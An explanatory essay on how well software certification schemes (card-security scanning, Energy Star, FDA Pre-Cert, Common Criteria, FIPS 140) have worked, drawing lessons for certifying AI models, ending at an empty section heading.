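# The track record of software and algorithm certification, and what it means for certifying AI models

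## What a software certificate claims and how to judge its record

Software certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a program, the process behind it or the firm that makes it meets a stated set of requirements. Governments, professional bodies and companies have run certification schemes for decades, covering products such as payment systems, voting machines, aircraft controls and medical records. The certificate replaces an inspection that the buyer cannot make. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hidden property. Some, such as whether a system treats different groups fairly, can be seen only after many observations, which an organised third party can gather but a single buyer usually cannot. Others, such as how hard the developer tested the system before release, can be seen only with inside access.

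Policymakers now want similar schemes for AI. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, describes proposals that range from audits of particular uses to a government body that would approve AI systems before release. It also warns that a badly built scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people". We can check that worry against the record of the older software schemes.

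### The chain behind a certificate

An online shop that accepts payment cards, for example, must give its bank a security certificate to keep its account open. Visa, MasterCard and other card brands set up a council, which writes a security standard of 12 requirements, broken down into 79 detailed items. The council also approves the companies that may scan shops for compliance. To be approved, a company must pay a fee and pass a supervised trial on a test site. There were 97 approved companies in April 2019. The shop hires and pays one of them, which probes the shop's servers over the internet and issues a certificate once it finds nothing that it thinks the shop must fix. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) found approved scanners charging from $250 to $2,995 a year. The cardholders, whose data is at stake, have no role in the process.

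Every certificate involves some version of these roles. A scheme owner writes or adopts the requirements and the rules for checking them. An accreditor approves the assessor, the assessor examines what is being certified, and a certifier (often the same company as the assessor) issues the certificate. The applicant usually pays. The relying party, here the bank, acts on the certificate without repeating the work. In Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, laboratories test the appliance and separate certification bodies decide on the label. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recognises and oversees both.

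*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, notes that accreditors declare their own compliance with the international standard for accreditors. They do so because they are at the top of the hierarchy, with no higher body to accredit them. Peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies examine one another, adds some confidence to these declarations.

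In the leading family of proposals for frontier AI, the state would set safety outcomes and license private "independent verification organizations", which would compete to certify developers at the developers' expense. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. The card scheme and most of the schemes with a long record have the same arrangement.

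### What kind of certificate

People use several words loosely for what this chain produces. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines certification as a statement by a third party and a declaration as the same statement made by the supplier about itself. Carnahan and Phelps think self-declaration is suitable where a failure would do little harm, penalties exist for false claims, or someone can pull bad products off the market. "Attestation" has two meanings. ISO uses it for all such statements, whoever makes them. Accountants use it more narrowly for an auditor's signed opinion on claims that the audited firm makes about itself, so the firm has a large say in what the auditor examines. An audit is the gathering and weighing of evidence against requirements, and it may lead to a certificate, an opinion or nothing public. A licence permits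 the holder to do something that the law otherwise forbids, whether or not anybody has tested anything.

What a certificate covers matters as much as the type of statement it makes. A product certificate normally covers a particular version and configuration of a product. A process certificate covers how a firm works. An ISO 9001 auditor, for example, checks a firm's system for managing quality, so a firm with a genuine certificate can still ship a bad program. An organisation certificate covers the firm as a whole, including its defences against intrusion. Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven AI certification programmes and proposals in 2021. Some certified systems, some people and some organisations, but none certified the management of the development process. Some schemes also award an assurance level, which grades how thoroughly the assessor examined the product, not how safe it is.

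Certification schemes also differ in who requires the certificate. US law makes certification mandatory for radio transmitters. Energy Star is voluntary, but federal agencies must buy products that carry its label or a sister designation, and tax credits and rebates have favoured them. Banks require shops to meet the card standard. Schemes that are formally voluntary but required by buyers are common. A firm that needs a certificate only to keep an account or a contract has reason to seek the cheapest assessor who will pass it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the European Union postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay leaves buyers there dependent on voluntary assurance for longer.

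### Pass rates and rubber stamps

Whether a certification scheme is a rubber stamp depends on how often sound products pass and how often unsound ones do. If the two rates are nearly equal, a buyer learns almost nothing from the certificate about whether the product is sound.

Suppose companies submit 100 products for certification, and 20 of them are unsafe. The assessor passes 95% of the safe products and 60% of the unsafe ones.

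| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Refused | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| All applicants | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 88 certified products, 12 (13.6%) are unsafe. If the assessor had certified every product, 20% would have been unsafe. So a certificate is some evidence of safety, though weaker evidence than most buyers would guess. A refusal is much more informative, since two thirds of the refused products are unsafe.

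In general, if a share *b* of applicants is unsafe, and unsafe and safe products pass at rates *u* and *s*, the unsafe share among certified products is *bu* / (*bu* + (1 − *b*)*s*). When *u* equals *s*, this reduces to *b*, the unsafe share among applicants. The result also depends on who applies. If weaker firms apply more readily (adverse selection) and 40 of the 100 applicants are unsafe, 29.6% of the products the same assessor certifies will be unsafe.

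The overall pass rate, the figure schemes most often have available, is very weak evidence of how well an assessor separates safe products from unsafe ones. Suppose 80 of 100 products are safe. If an assessor passes 88 of them at random, about 20% of the certified products will be unsafe. An assessor who passes all 80 safe products and 8 unsafe ones has the same 88% pass rate, but only 9.1% of the certified products are unsafe.

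To learn *u*, somebody has to know independently which products are bad, and one way is to submit bad ones on purpose. *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports such a test by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, at a time when most manufacturers certified their own products for the label. Investigators set up four fake companies and submitted 20 fictitious products. The programme approved 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a computer monitor that was approved within 30 minutes. It refused two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. GAO gave its products paper specifications that met the criteria, so the test measured how well the programme resisted fraud, and it left out the checks that officials said they made on goods already in shops. Still, the programme required independent verification for only 4 of the 20, and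 GAO judged the controls effective in two of those cases, where Energy Star chose the specific firm that did the verification.

The other way is to measure again. The best example comes from outside software, in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must hire and pay a private auditor to report their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent technicians to take the same readings at the same plants at nearly the same time. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Even if all of the 7% that auditors reported as over the limit really were over, so were at least 52 of every 93 plants that passed, or 56%. The figure would have been 59% if the auditors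 had passed everyone, so a pass was almost no evidence that a plant complied. Day-to-day variation in emissions would not explain why 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell.

The researchers changed the auditors' terms at a random half of the study's 473 plants. They assigned each plant an auditor, paid the auditors a flat fee from a common pool, re-checked a random sample of readings and, in the second year, tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

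### Two ways to fail

Gujarat's auditors certified something false. Management scholars call this symbol-substance decoupling, where a firm holds a certificate without meeting its requirements. In means-ends decoupling, the firm meets every requirement but the goal is still missed. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential of the two.

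Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard covering a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element will not ensure that the pot is electrically safe, however honest the laboratory. The card scheme has a similar gap. A remote scan cannot reveal whether a shop stores card numbers in readable form, so the scheme relies on a questionnaire that the shop fills in about itself, plus an on-site audit that only large merchants need. A careful scanner could therefore certify a shop that stores card numbers in a form thieves could read.

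In 2013 the retailer Target lost the details of 40 million cards because of insecure practices inside its network, although it held compliant status under the card standard. Perhaps the assessor missed a violation, or perhaps the standard required too little. These two failures can look the same from the outside, but a scheme owner has to find out which one occurred, because the first calls for better assessors and the second for better requirements.

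The repairs can also conflict. To stop firms from complying only on paper, a scheme owner writes concrete, uniform rules that an assessor can check, and attaches strong incentives to them. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that where nobody fully understands which practices produce which outcomes, such rules fit many cases badly and discourage firms from using their own judgement. The argument is conceptual, illustrated with sustainability labels, and does not estimate the size of the effect, but AI looks like the sort of field it describes. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to use a particular demographically diverse dataset, which would hold their systems back once a better dataset appeared.

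### Reading a scheme's record

Since the two pass rates are seldom known, outsiders have to judge a scheme from less direct evidence. The evidence most favorable to certifiers is the number of flaws that applicants fix before approval. Rahaman and colleagues measured this by building a working online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. They ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the council's approved list, repaired only what each company insisted on, and repeated the scan until the shop passed. The strictest company required 21 repairs, a real gain in security, but left 7 of the 29 flaws in place. The laxest approved company left 18, and one of the unapproved ones left 25. None of the six noticed either of two flaws that let an attacker insert commands into the shop's database, both rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A count of repairs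 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws there were to begin with, and a high count may only mean that applicants' systems had many flaws at the start.

Refusals are easier to count but also easier to misinterpret. All six scanners eventually certified the shop, so the strictest and the most lenient had the same final refusal rate of zero. A low rate may mean that applicants fixed problems during the assessment, as happened with the strictest scanner, or that the assessor required almost nothing. Applicants who expect to fail can also withdraw or switch assessors before anyone records a refusal. Some refusals are mistakes, so a scheme can look rigorous because it rejects sound products.

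The number of withdrawals depends on surveillance, the checks that certifiers make after issuing a certificate to see whether it still holds. Without surveillance there will be few withdrawals, however many products fail to comply. The count can also overstate failures, because the ISO definition of withdrawal includes those the certificate holder requested. After the GAO test, the Energy Star programme moved from self-certification to outside certifiers (Schwartz, 2010, *Energy Star to Require Third-Party Testing*). It now re-tests products bought off the shelf. EPA (2024) lists 1,218 models in the 2023 round of re-testing and 74 disqualified that year, but some of the 74 had failed in earlier rounds, so the ratio of the two, 6%, is not the failure rate for 2023. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes certificates that would drop in grade, or go to review, as soon as the system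 changed materially. Under such a rule, frequent downgrades could mean that the certification scheme is working.

Flaws that outsiders find later are the closest we have to direct evidence of false passes, meaning certificates for things that fail the requirements or have a flaw the scheme was meant to exclude. Rahaman and colleagues scanned 1,203 live online shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. They could run only 17 kinds of check without disturbing the sites, so the true figure may well be higher. The result reflects the card regime as a whole, including the banks, and cannot be attributed to any one scanner. Discoveries like these also depend on where researchers and attackers see money or interest, so an obscure certified product may have no known flaws only because nobody has looked for them.

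Buyers most want to know whether certified products turn out better than uncertified ones. The closest evidence concerns management standards, and reviewers read it differently. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which firms certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, more often had the required practices, and in which those practices were associated with better environmental performance. Wijen, who reviews a broader range of sustainability standards, calls the evidence inconclusive, with some studies finding a benefit, one a modest benefit, and others none or a negative correlation. The effect is hard to measure partly because firms choose whether to apply. A good firm may seek a certificate because it will pass easily, and a weak one because it needs the reputation, so certified firms may already be better or worse than others before they are assessed. Comparing the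 same firms before and after certification helps somewhat. Random assignment, which Duflo and colleagues used for auditors, would give stronger evidence, but few scheme owners can assign certification at random.

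## Choosing what to certify: the FDA's attempt to approve companies instead of products

Anyone designing a certification scheme has to decide early whether to certify products or the companies that make them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews medical software product by product. From 2017 to 2022, it ran a pilot with nine companies, called Pre-Cert, to explore whether it could instead approve a trustworthy developer once and then let that developer's products reach patients with a shorter review or none.

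### Why product review fits software badly

The FDA reviews medical devices under a 1976 law, using procedures it designed around hardware. In the working model for the pilot, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the FDA noted that hardware makers change a product every few months or years, while software developers do so every few weeks or months. If a significant change needs a new submission, patients may wait for an improvement the developer has already finished. The FDA also doubted that reading code would reveal enough about safety, since medical software often affects patients indirectly, such as by changing what a doctor decides.

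Another argument for Pre-Cert was that it would reduce duplication. Much of what a developer submits about a product describes how the company writes and tests software, and the FDA used those documents as indirect evidence of a well-defined, repeatable process. A company with ten products therefore submits much the same evidence ten times. Pre-Cert would examine the company's process once and leave only the facts specific to each product for individual review.

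Relying on company appraisals is safe only if a good process reliably yields a good product. The FDA's 2019 test plan, *Software Precertification Program*, treated this as a hypothesis. If the FDA found that excellence in a company was "highly correlated" with excellence in its individual products, that would support using company appraisals as part of the evidence for approval. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), listed the same idea among the "fundamental premises" of the agency's work.

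### How Pre-Cert would have worked

The process began with an "excellence appraisal" of the company. A team of FDA staff, including software, clinical and compliance experts, would spend a few days with the people who built the software. They would look for evidence of five qualities: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a "proactive culture". The FDA stressed that this was not an audit. A company would decide which part of its business to have appraised, so a large firm could put forward a single unit. It would also choose its own measures of excellence. One of the FDA's examples was a firm that tracks how fast it brings changes to market and how favourably users react to new features, but a dangerous program could score well on both measures.

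A company that passed would receive one of two levels. Level 1 was open to companies with little or no record of delivering software products, while Level 2 required a proven record.

The company would then use an international risk scale to work out whether a product needed review. The scale combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with how directly the software's output determines care. A Level 1 firm could release certain low-risk products without review, and a Level 2 firm could do the same with certain moderate-risk ones. Software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition would always need review at its first release and after major changes. Minor changes would not need review at any risk level.

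If a product did need review, the FDA would skip the documents about the development process and read those about the product, such as the clinical evidence, the hazard analysis and the cybersecurity threat model. Once the product was in use, the company would send the FDA regular summaries of its performance indicators, perhaps every quarter. A merger, a move into a new field of medicine or a run of safety problems could trigger a new appraisal of the company. The FDA did not intend to publish individual companies' results, so outsiders could not have used them to check whether a company still deserved its status.

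### What the FDA tested

The FDA planned two tests to compare the new route with the old one. For the retrospective test, staff cut the files of previously reviewed products down to what a shortened review would contain and added a mock appraisal summary. Experienced reviewers then judged whether they could reach a decision from this package. In a mid-year update, the FDA (2019) reported that they generally could. But the team had based the summary on visits to the pilot companies and on public comments, not on an appraisal of the company behind each product. The test could therefore show whether the reduced paperwork would be enough if the company were good, but not whether good companies make safer products.

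The FDA's final report describes the same test less favorably. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company was certified or a detailed report to study alongside the product. Summaries with a level of detail in between "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

In the prospective test, companies filed a full conventional application, which the FDA used for its official decision. A separate team received a reduced package, with appraisal results in place of some software documents, and could request anything it found missing. MobiHealthNews reported that the first product announced for this route was Somryst, a digital treatment for insomnia from the pilot company Pear Therapeutics. In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA reported that reviewers could not do without documents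 linking the clinical evidence to the product's intended use. Reviewers varied in which of the withheld software documents they needed to match an ordinary review, and the agency had not yet worked out why.

Neither the FDA's updates nor the main text of its final report gives the number of products that went through these tests. The final report refers only to "few devices being available". FDA Law Blog, written by lawyers and device experts, had already noted that the 2020 summary left the number and type of participating companies unclear. The FDA's statements about the results were also inconsistent. In its mid-year update, the agency said it had "confirmed" that appraisals could give a comprehensive view of a company's capabilities. But two months later, according to the slides for *U.S. FDA Update* (2019) by Jeffrey Shuren, the head of its device centre, firm conclusions would need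 more appraisals.

More cases would not have solved the main problem, which was that the test plan compared decisions under the new route with the FDA's ordinary decisions and did not follow what later happened to patients. The FDA would consider the model confirmed once its framework stopped changing from one submission to the next, but a framework can be stable and still be inaccurate. The plan also described its outcome in advance, stating that at the end the FDA "will have demonstrated" that the new evidence met the legal requirements.

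### 250 indicators and no common scale

Continuous monitoring was supposed to make up for lighter review, so the choice of indicators mattered. The FDA gathered more than 250 from the companies, a public workshop, written comments and the literature. Many overlapped because firms used different terms and formulas for similar things. The agency sorted them into nine groups, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a bad release).

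One typical indicator is defect density, the number of confirmed defects per thousand lines of code. If one firm reports two and another reports six, the second may write worse software, search harder for defects, or count trivial ones that the first ignores. The FDA published formulas but left out the ranges that firms considered acceptable, and it reported no analysis linking any indicator to patient harm. It had even more trouble finding measures of whether the products improved anyone's health, though companies had plenty of data on how people used them.

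The early appraisals also had no criteria fixed in advance, because the FDA wanted to learn which ones to use. It later acknowledged that the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions.

The FDA found that indicators showing a process at work were more informative than the written procedures alone, and that remote appraisals were useful, though shallower than visits. It also concluded that it could consider some information about a company's processes once for several products. In *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2022) complained that the final report contained none of the "key findings" promised in its title, which is a little harsh given these results.

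### Does a good company predict a safe product?

The pilot did not show whether well-run companies make safer products. In *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, a page of questions and answers, the FDA explained that it did not intend to certify any company during the tests, so there were no certified firms whose products could be compared with those of other firms. The participants were also an unusual group. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that the FDA chose the nine from more than 100 applicants, and that they included Apple, Roche and Johnson & Johnson. Researchers would need some badly run companies in the sample for comparison, and few of those are likely to volunteer for a regulator's pilot.

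The FDA's most important finding was that company appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It was not yet ready to name even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. This was a clear retreat from the 2019 proposal, which would have let Level 2 firms release some moderate-risk products without review. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, suggested that the agency may in effect have validated the need for product review at this level of risk. "Validated" overstates the evidence, because the FDA reasoned from the variety of devices and uses and did not count unsafe products that an appraisal would have let through. Still, the finding is more credible because the agency had good reason to want its own programme to succeed.

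### Early objections

Critics had raised several of these problems years before. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA in October 2018. According to MedTech Dive, the agency replied the following June that precertification was critical to smart oversight of a rapidly changing field. The senators then sent 18 more questions, which covered the appraisals, the pilot's legal basis and the value of data from products in use. More concretely, the FDA gave assurances that every product in the pilot still went through ordinary review, and that products from certified companies would have to meet the same legal standard as any others. Ordinary review protected patients during the pilot, but the assurances left open how appraising a company could establish that its products met the standard.

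Critics raised opposite concerns about how Pre-Cert would treat new companies. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the American Medical Association objected to Level 1 certificates for firms with no experience of medical software. The FDA replied that a firm of any size should have a chance to qualify, and that Level 1 would exempt only lower-risk products. Al-Faruque (2022) reported in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who mostly represents established device companies, thought appraisals would favour established companies because they have more data to show. Both concerns are reasonable, because a long record is probably the best evidence about a developer, but a scheme that demands one will keep new developers out.

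Another device lawyer, quoted by Inside Health Policy, compared the FDA's 2019 update to promotional language and asked whether companies could manipulate the programme to gain an unfair advantage. The pilot did not show whether they could, because the FDA never ran a test like GAO's submission of fictitious products to Energy Star.

### Why the pilot ended

The FDA closed the pilot in September 2022 because it judged the model impractical under its existing powers. Several legal limits kept the test small. A US agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or firms the same questions, so the FDA stopped at nine firms. It had also tied the pilot to its De Novo route, which covers new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. When the FDA approves a device this way, it can write special rules for that kind of device. Rules written for a pilot product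 would have bound every later equivalent, including those from companies outside the pilot. Industry groups questioned the choice of De Novo in 2019, but MedTech Dive reported that the FDA considered it sufficient for the test.

The FDA also could not require participants to provide anything beyond what the law already required. They volunteered a great deal, but the agency struggled to turn it into a method it could repeat across companies.

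Thompson told Al-Faruque that the FDA should have known from the start that it lacked the authority, and blamed the industry for encouraging it. Wider powers would have permitted a larger and better test but would not have guaranteed a favourable result. A legislator who grants such powers should ask for that test before allowing any exemptions.

### Approving changes in advance

Thompson preferred a narrower idea that the FDA had proposed in a 2019 paper on AI devices that change after release. The company making a device would specify beforehand how the algorithm may change and how the company will test each change, and the FDA would review this protocol along with the device. Thompson thought existing law already allowed much of this, and said the FDA had approved several products on that basis. The pilot's legal framework, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), similarly allowed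 special rules for a type of device to permit some modifications without a new review.

In December 2022 Congress gave the idea an explicit legal basis, under the name "predetermined change control plan", in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Once the FDA has approved a plan, the maker can make changes consistent with it without a new submission. Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, a plan should describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

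For example, the plan for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that each new version detects at least 95% of the strokes in a reserved set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If a version met both conditions, the maker could release it without asking the FDA again. The maker could not use the plan to release a version that detected only 93% of the strokes, or one that also looked for tumours, a use the plan does not cover.

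Here the FDA approves one product together with a limited range of its future versions. The agency has seen the tests and the pass marks, but it still depends on the company to run the tests honestly, as regulators do when aircraft makers change software without outside assessment. The protocol can also be weak. If the maker retrains the program 50 times and checks every attempt against the same scans, one version may pass by luck, so a good plan limits how often the maker can reuse the test set or requires fresh scans.

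Certification of whole companies has made no comparable progress. In July 2026 the FDA's page on the pilot, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, still said that a new approach would require a change in the law. However good its maker's reputation, an AI device that needs FDA authorisation must therefore obtain it as a product, with or without a plan for later changes.

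### When to certify the developer

To justify exempting a developer's products from review, a scheme owner would need evidence that products from approved firms fail less often than those from other firms. Assessors would have to grade the firms before anyone knew the outcomes, the sample would have to include mediocre firms, and an independent party would have to count the failures.

Detecting a difference in safety between excellent and ordinary firms would also take a lot of products. Suppose that 4% of medical software products from ordinary firms have a serious safety failure, compared with 2% of those from excellent firms, and that failures are independent. If nine excellent firms release three products each, there is a 58% chance that none of the 27 fails. Nine ordinary firms would have an equally clean record 33% of the time, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the firms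 were excellent. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 1,100 products in each group. Researchers could use fewer if they studied a more common outcome, such as defects found by independent testers.

AI developers would struggle to supply such evidence. A company that releases a few major models a year builds up a record slowly. A new model may also have dangerous abilities that its predecessors lacked, so a buyer can learn only a limited amount about it from a certificate for the company's AI management system.

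Until better evidence exists, a company certificate can reasonably spare a developer from proving the same practices again for every product, such as how it controls changes or issues urgent repairs. The FDA suggested this approach for the future. Companies would be appraised at every level of risk, and product reviews would concentrate on clinical performance, cybersecurity and anything else that company appraisals cannot assess.

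Exempting a product altogether is a bigger step, and is easiest to defend when failures are mild, users notice them quickly and the developer can undo them. Even then, the scheme owner should test a random sample of the exempted products, much as the researchers in Gujarat re-checked the auditors' readings. An assessor should examine the product itself if one failure could do serious harm, if the product does something its developer's earlier products did not, or if nobody would notice its failures in ordinary use. For example, a program that misses cancers in one group of patients may draw no complaints for years, however well the company handles the complaints it gets.

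## Setting the boundary and depth of an evaluation: Common Criteria

Before an assessor can evaluate a product, someone has to specify which parts to examine, what conditions of use to assume, and how thorough to be. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of software and hardware, leaves many of these choices to the applicant. Governments created it in the 1990s by merging the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" with European and Canadian rulebooks, so that vendors could use one evaluation in several countries. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, counted 5,394 certified products by November 2023, ranging from databases to smartcard chips.

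### From security target to certificate

A vendor seeking a Common Criteria certificate begins by writing a security target. This document lists the security functions the vendor claims for the product and the conditions in which people should use it. It also defines the target of evaluation, meaning the exact versions, parts and settings the assessor will examine. For the certificate Microsoft obtained for Windows 2000 in October 2002, the target of evaluation was three editions of the system, each with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, running on listed types of hardware.

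A vendor can pick requirements from the standard's catalogue or adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set for one type of product. Microsoft adopted the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), in which the US National Security Agency updated a set of requirements from the Orange Book.

The vendor then hires and pays an accredited laboratory. SAIC, the laboratory Microsoft hired, studied the system's design documents, the company's development procedures and its test results. Its staff installed Windows in five configurations and ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each. They also wrote their own tests, partly for areas they thought Microsoft had missed or covered poorly.

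A national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. In the United States, this body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). For Windows 2000, NIAP assigned a team from the Aerospace Corporation to attend SAIC's meetings and review its plans and reports. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) records the outcome and states that the report is not a government endorsement of the product.

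Other countries then accept the certificate under a recognition agreement. According to Route Fifty's *Under attack*, more than a dozen countries had joined by 2007, and they accepted one another's certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. The agreement spares vendors from repeating the evaluation in each country, but it also means that buyers in every member country depend on the least strict laboratory in any of them.

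### What the assurance levels measure

The seven levels differ in how much evidence the developer must supply and how hard the assessor must look.

| Level | Official name | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Assessor checks the described functions and runs some tests |
| 2 | Structurally tested | Developer supplies an outline of the design and its own test results |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller testing, and controls on the place of development |
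| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More detailed design, and some of the source code |
| 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design in a structured notation, and tougher attack testing |
| 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Attack testing that assumes highly capable attackers |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical proof about key parts of the design |

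A vendor can also add individual requirements beyond its chosen level, usually marked with a plus sign. Windows 2000, for example, was evaluated at level 4 with an extra requirement for handling reported flaws.

None of these levels indicates how demanding the security requirements are. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, gives the example of a customer who needs a program that always paints the screen black. A program that very reliably paints the screen red could earn a level 4 certificate for doing so, but it would be useless to that customer. Shapiro concludes that a level means nothing until the buyer knows which requirements the assessor checked. NIAP has given a similar warning, describing the level as only "a convenient reference for the amount of analysis and testing".

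Some critics went further and exaggerated how little the evaluators tested. SAIC ran Microsoft's tests of access control, authentication and privileges on working copies of Windows. Yet Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Route Fifty that evaluators were testing the paperwork and not the product, and Shapiro wrote that a level 4 evaluation need not examine the software at all.

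Still, much of the work at this level concerns documents and procedures. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the standard's main assumption is that a correct development process will most likely produce a secure product. The FDA relied on a similar assumption in Pre-Cert, and the pilot never established whether it was true.

### How a boundary can empty a certificate

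The NSA wrote its profile for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidental or casual breaches, and stated that it was not meant for places facing determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. The NSA also assumed that every other computer on the network was under the same management and followed the same security rules. Hardly any computer connected to the internet meets that condition. Shapiro told buyers this meant they should not connect Windows 2000 to the internet or use it for email.

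The evaluation did cover some misbehaviour by insiders, though not a serious attack from outside. NIAP described the setting as "relatively benign" but noted that users might try to bypass the controls or exceed their permissions. *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), an article in Redmond Channel Partner for readers who worked with Microsoft products, said the certificate meant Windows was "securable", not secure. Evaluation at a higher level would not have helped, because the assessor would only have checked the same modest requirements more carefully. Microsoft had few alternatives, however. Shapiro acknowledged that the profile it used was the most complete one for operating systems at the time, and that Linux would have done no better.

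A network camera received a certificate on an even stranger assumption, stated in its certification report: "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". Janovsky and colleagues infer that the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface, the obvious place to attack it. They also mention anecdotal evidence that some vendors narrow the boundary to avoid fixing weak parts of a product.

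Encrypted USB drives had a similar problem under another standard, FIPS 140. The US government uses it for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and decrypt data. Federal agencies that have to encrypt data must use modules validated under a programme that the US standards institute NIST runs jointly with a Canadian agency. Accredited laboratories test the modules. On 18 December 2009 the German security firm SySS published a way to read certified drives within seconds without the password, as IEEE Spectrum's *FIPS 140-2 Cerified Flash Drives Have Security Flaw* reported.

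SySS unlocked the drives without breaking their strong encryption, by exploiting a weakness in the program on the user's computer that checked the password. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) explains that when the password was correct, the program sent the drive a string of characters to unlock it. The string was the same whatever the password, so SySS wrote a tool that made the program send it even when the password was wrong.

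NIST initially judged that the fault lay in this program, not in the module it had certified. It began to review its process but had not revoked the certificates when Route Fifty reported the story in January 2010. If NIST was right, the certified module met its requirements while a thief could still read the owner's files, which is a clear case of means-ends decoupling. Schneier (2010), in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, blamed the common misunderstanding that a certified product must be secure. Buyers do assume this, but a scheme owner who knows this should draw the boundary of the evaluation around whatever protects the data.

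Mistakes can also occur where one certified product uses another. The smartcard Athena IDProtect had certificates under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140, yet small variations in the time it took to sign a message revealed information about its secret key. The card relied on a certified library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. According to the library's security target, the fast set lacked certain protections. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. The library worked as documented, so only someone examining how the card used it could have caught the error.

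An AI assessor could easily repeat these mistakes. A certificate based on testing a chatbot with only ordinary questions is valid only for a non-hostile user community. If the assessor tests a model alone and a customer then connects it to email and a payment account, most of the danger may lie outside the boundary of the evaluation. The scheme owner should therefore set the assumptions about users and connections and print them on the certificate.

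### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

The *sec-certs* study is the largest attempt to answer this question. Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. They wrote software to match each product's name with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of security flaws. They checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, and 89% of the matches were correct.

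They found at least one known flaw in 362 products, which is about 7% of the total and 53% of the 684 products that matched any entry in the database. Neither percentage is the rate of false passes. The 7% treats products with no match as having no known flaws, while the 53% covers products that often entered the database because somebody had reported a flaw in them. Both also count flaws anywhere in the product, including parts outside the target of evaluation.

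The certified products had much the same types of flaw as uncertified open-source software. The most common was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. About 59% of the flaws became public after certification. The other 41% were already public. Some vendors may have patched these before the evaluation, but the published documents do not make this clear. At least one vendor fixed three flaws three years after certification, though all three had been public before its product was certified.

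Janovsky and colleagues compared products' assurance levels with their known flaws using rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when two quantities are unrelated. A product's level had a correlation of −0.02 with its number of known flaws, which is indistinguishable from zero. Its correlation with the flaws' average severity was −0.28, so flaws in products at higher levels tended to be milder. Requirements for vulnerability assessment, in which the assessor looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them, correlated slightly more strongly with severity, at −0.34.

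The study describes the relationships with severity as strong, which seems overstated. A correlation of −0.28 means that the level accounts for about 8% of the variation in severity ranks. The figures also don't control for product type, and a simple device may be both easier to certify at a high level and less prone to severe flaws. A buyer can treat a higher level as weak evidence of milder flaws, but this study gives no reason to expect fewer flaws. It excluded smartcards, which laboratories attack hardest and for which the database has very few entries.

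### ROCA and EUCLEAK

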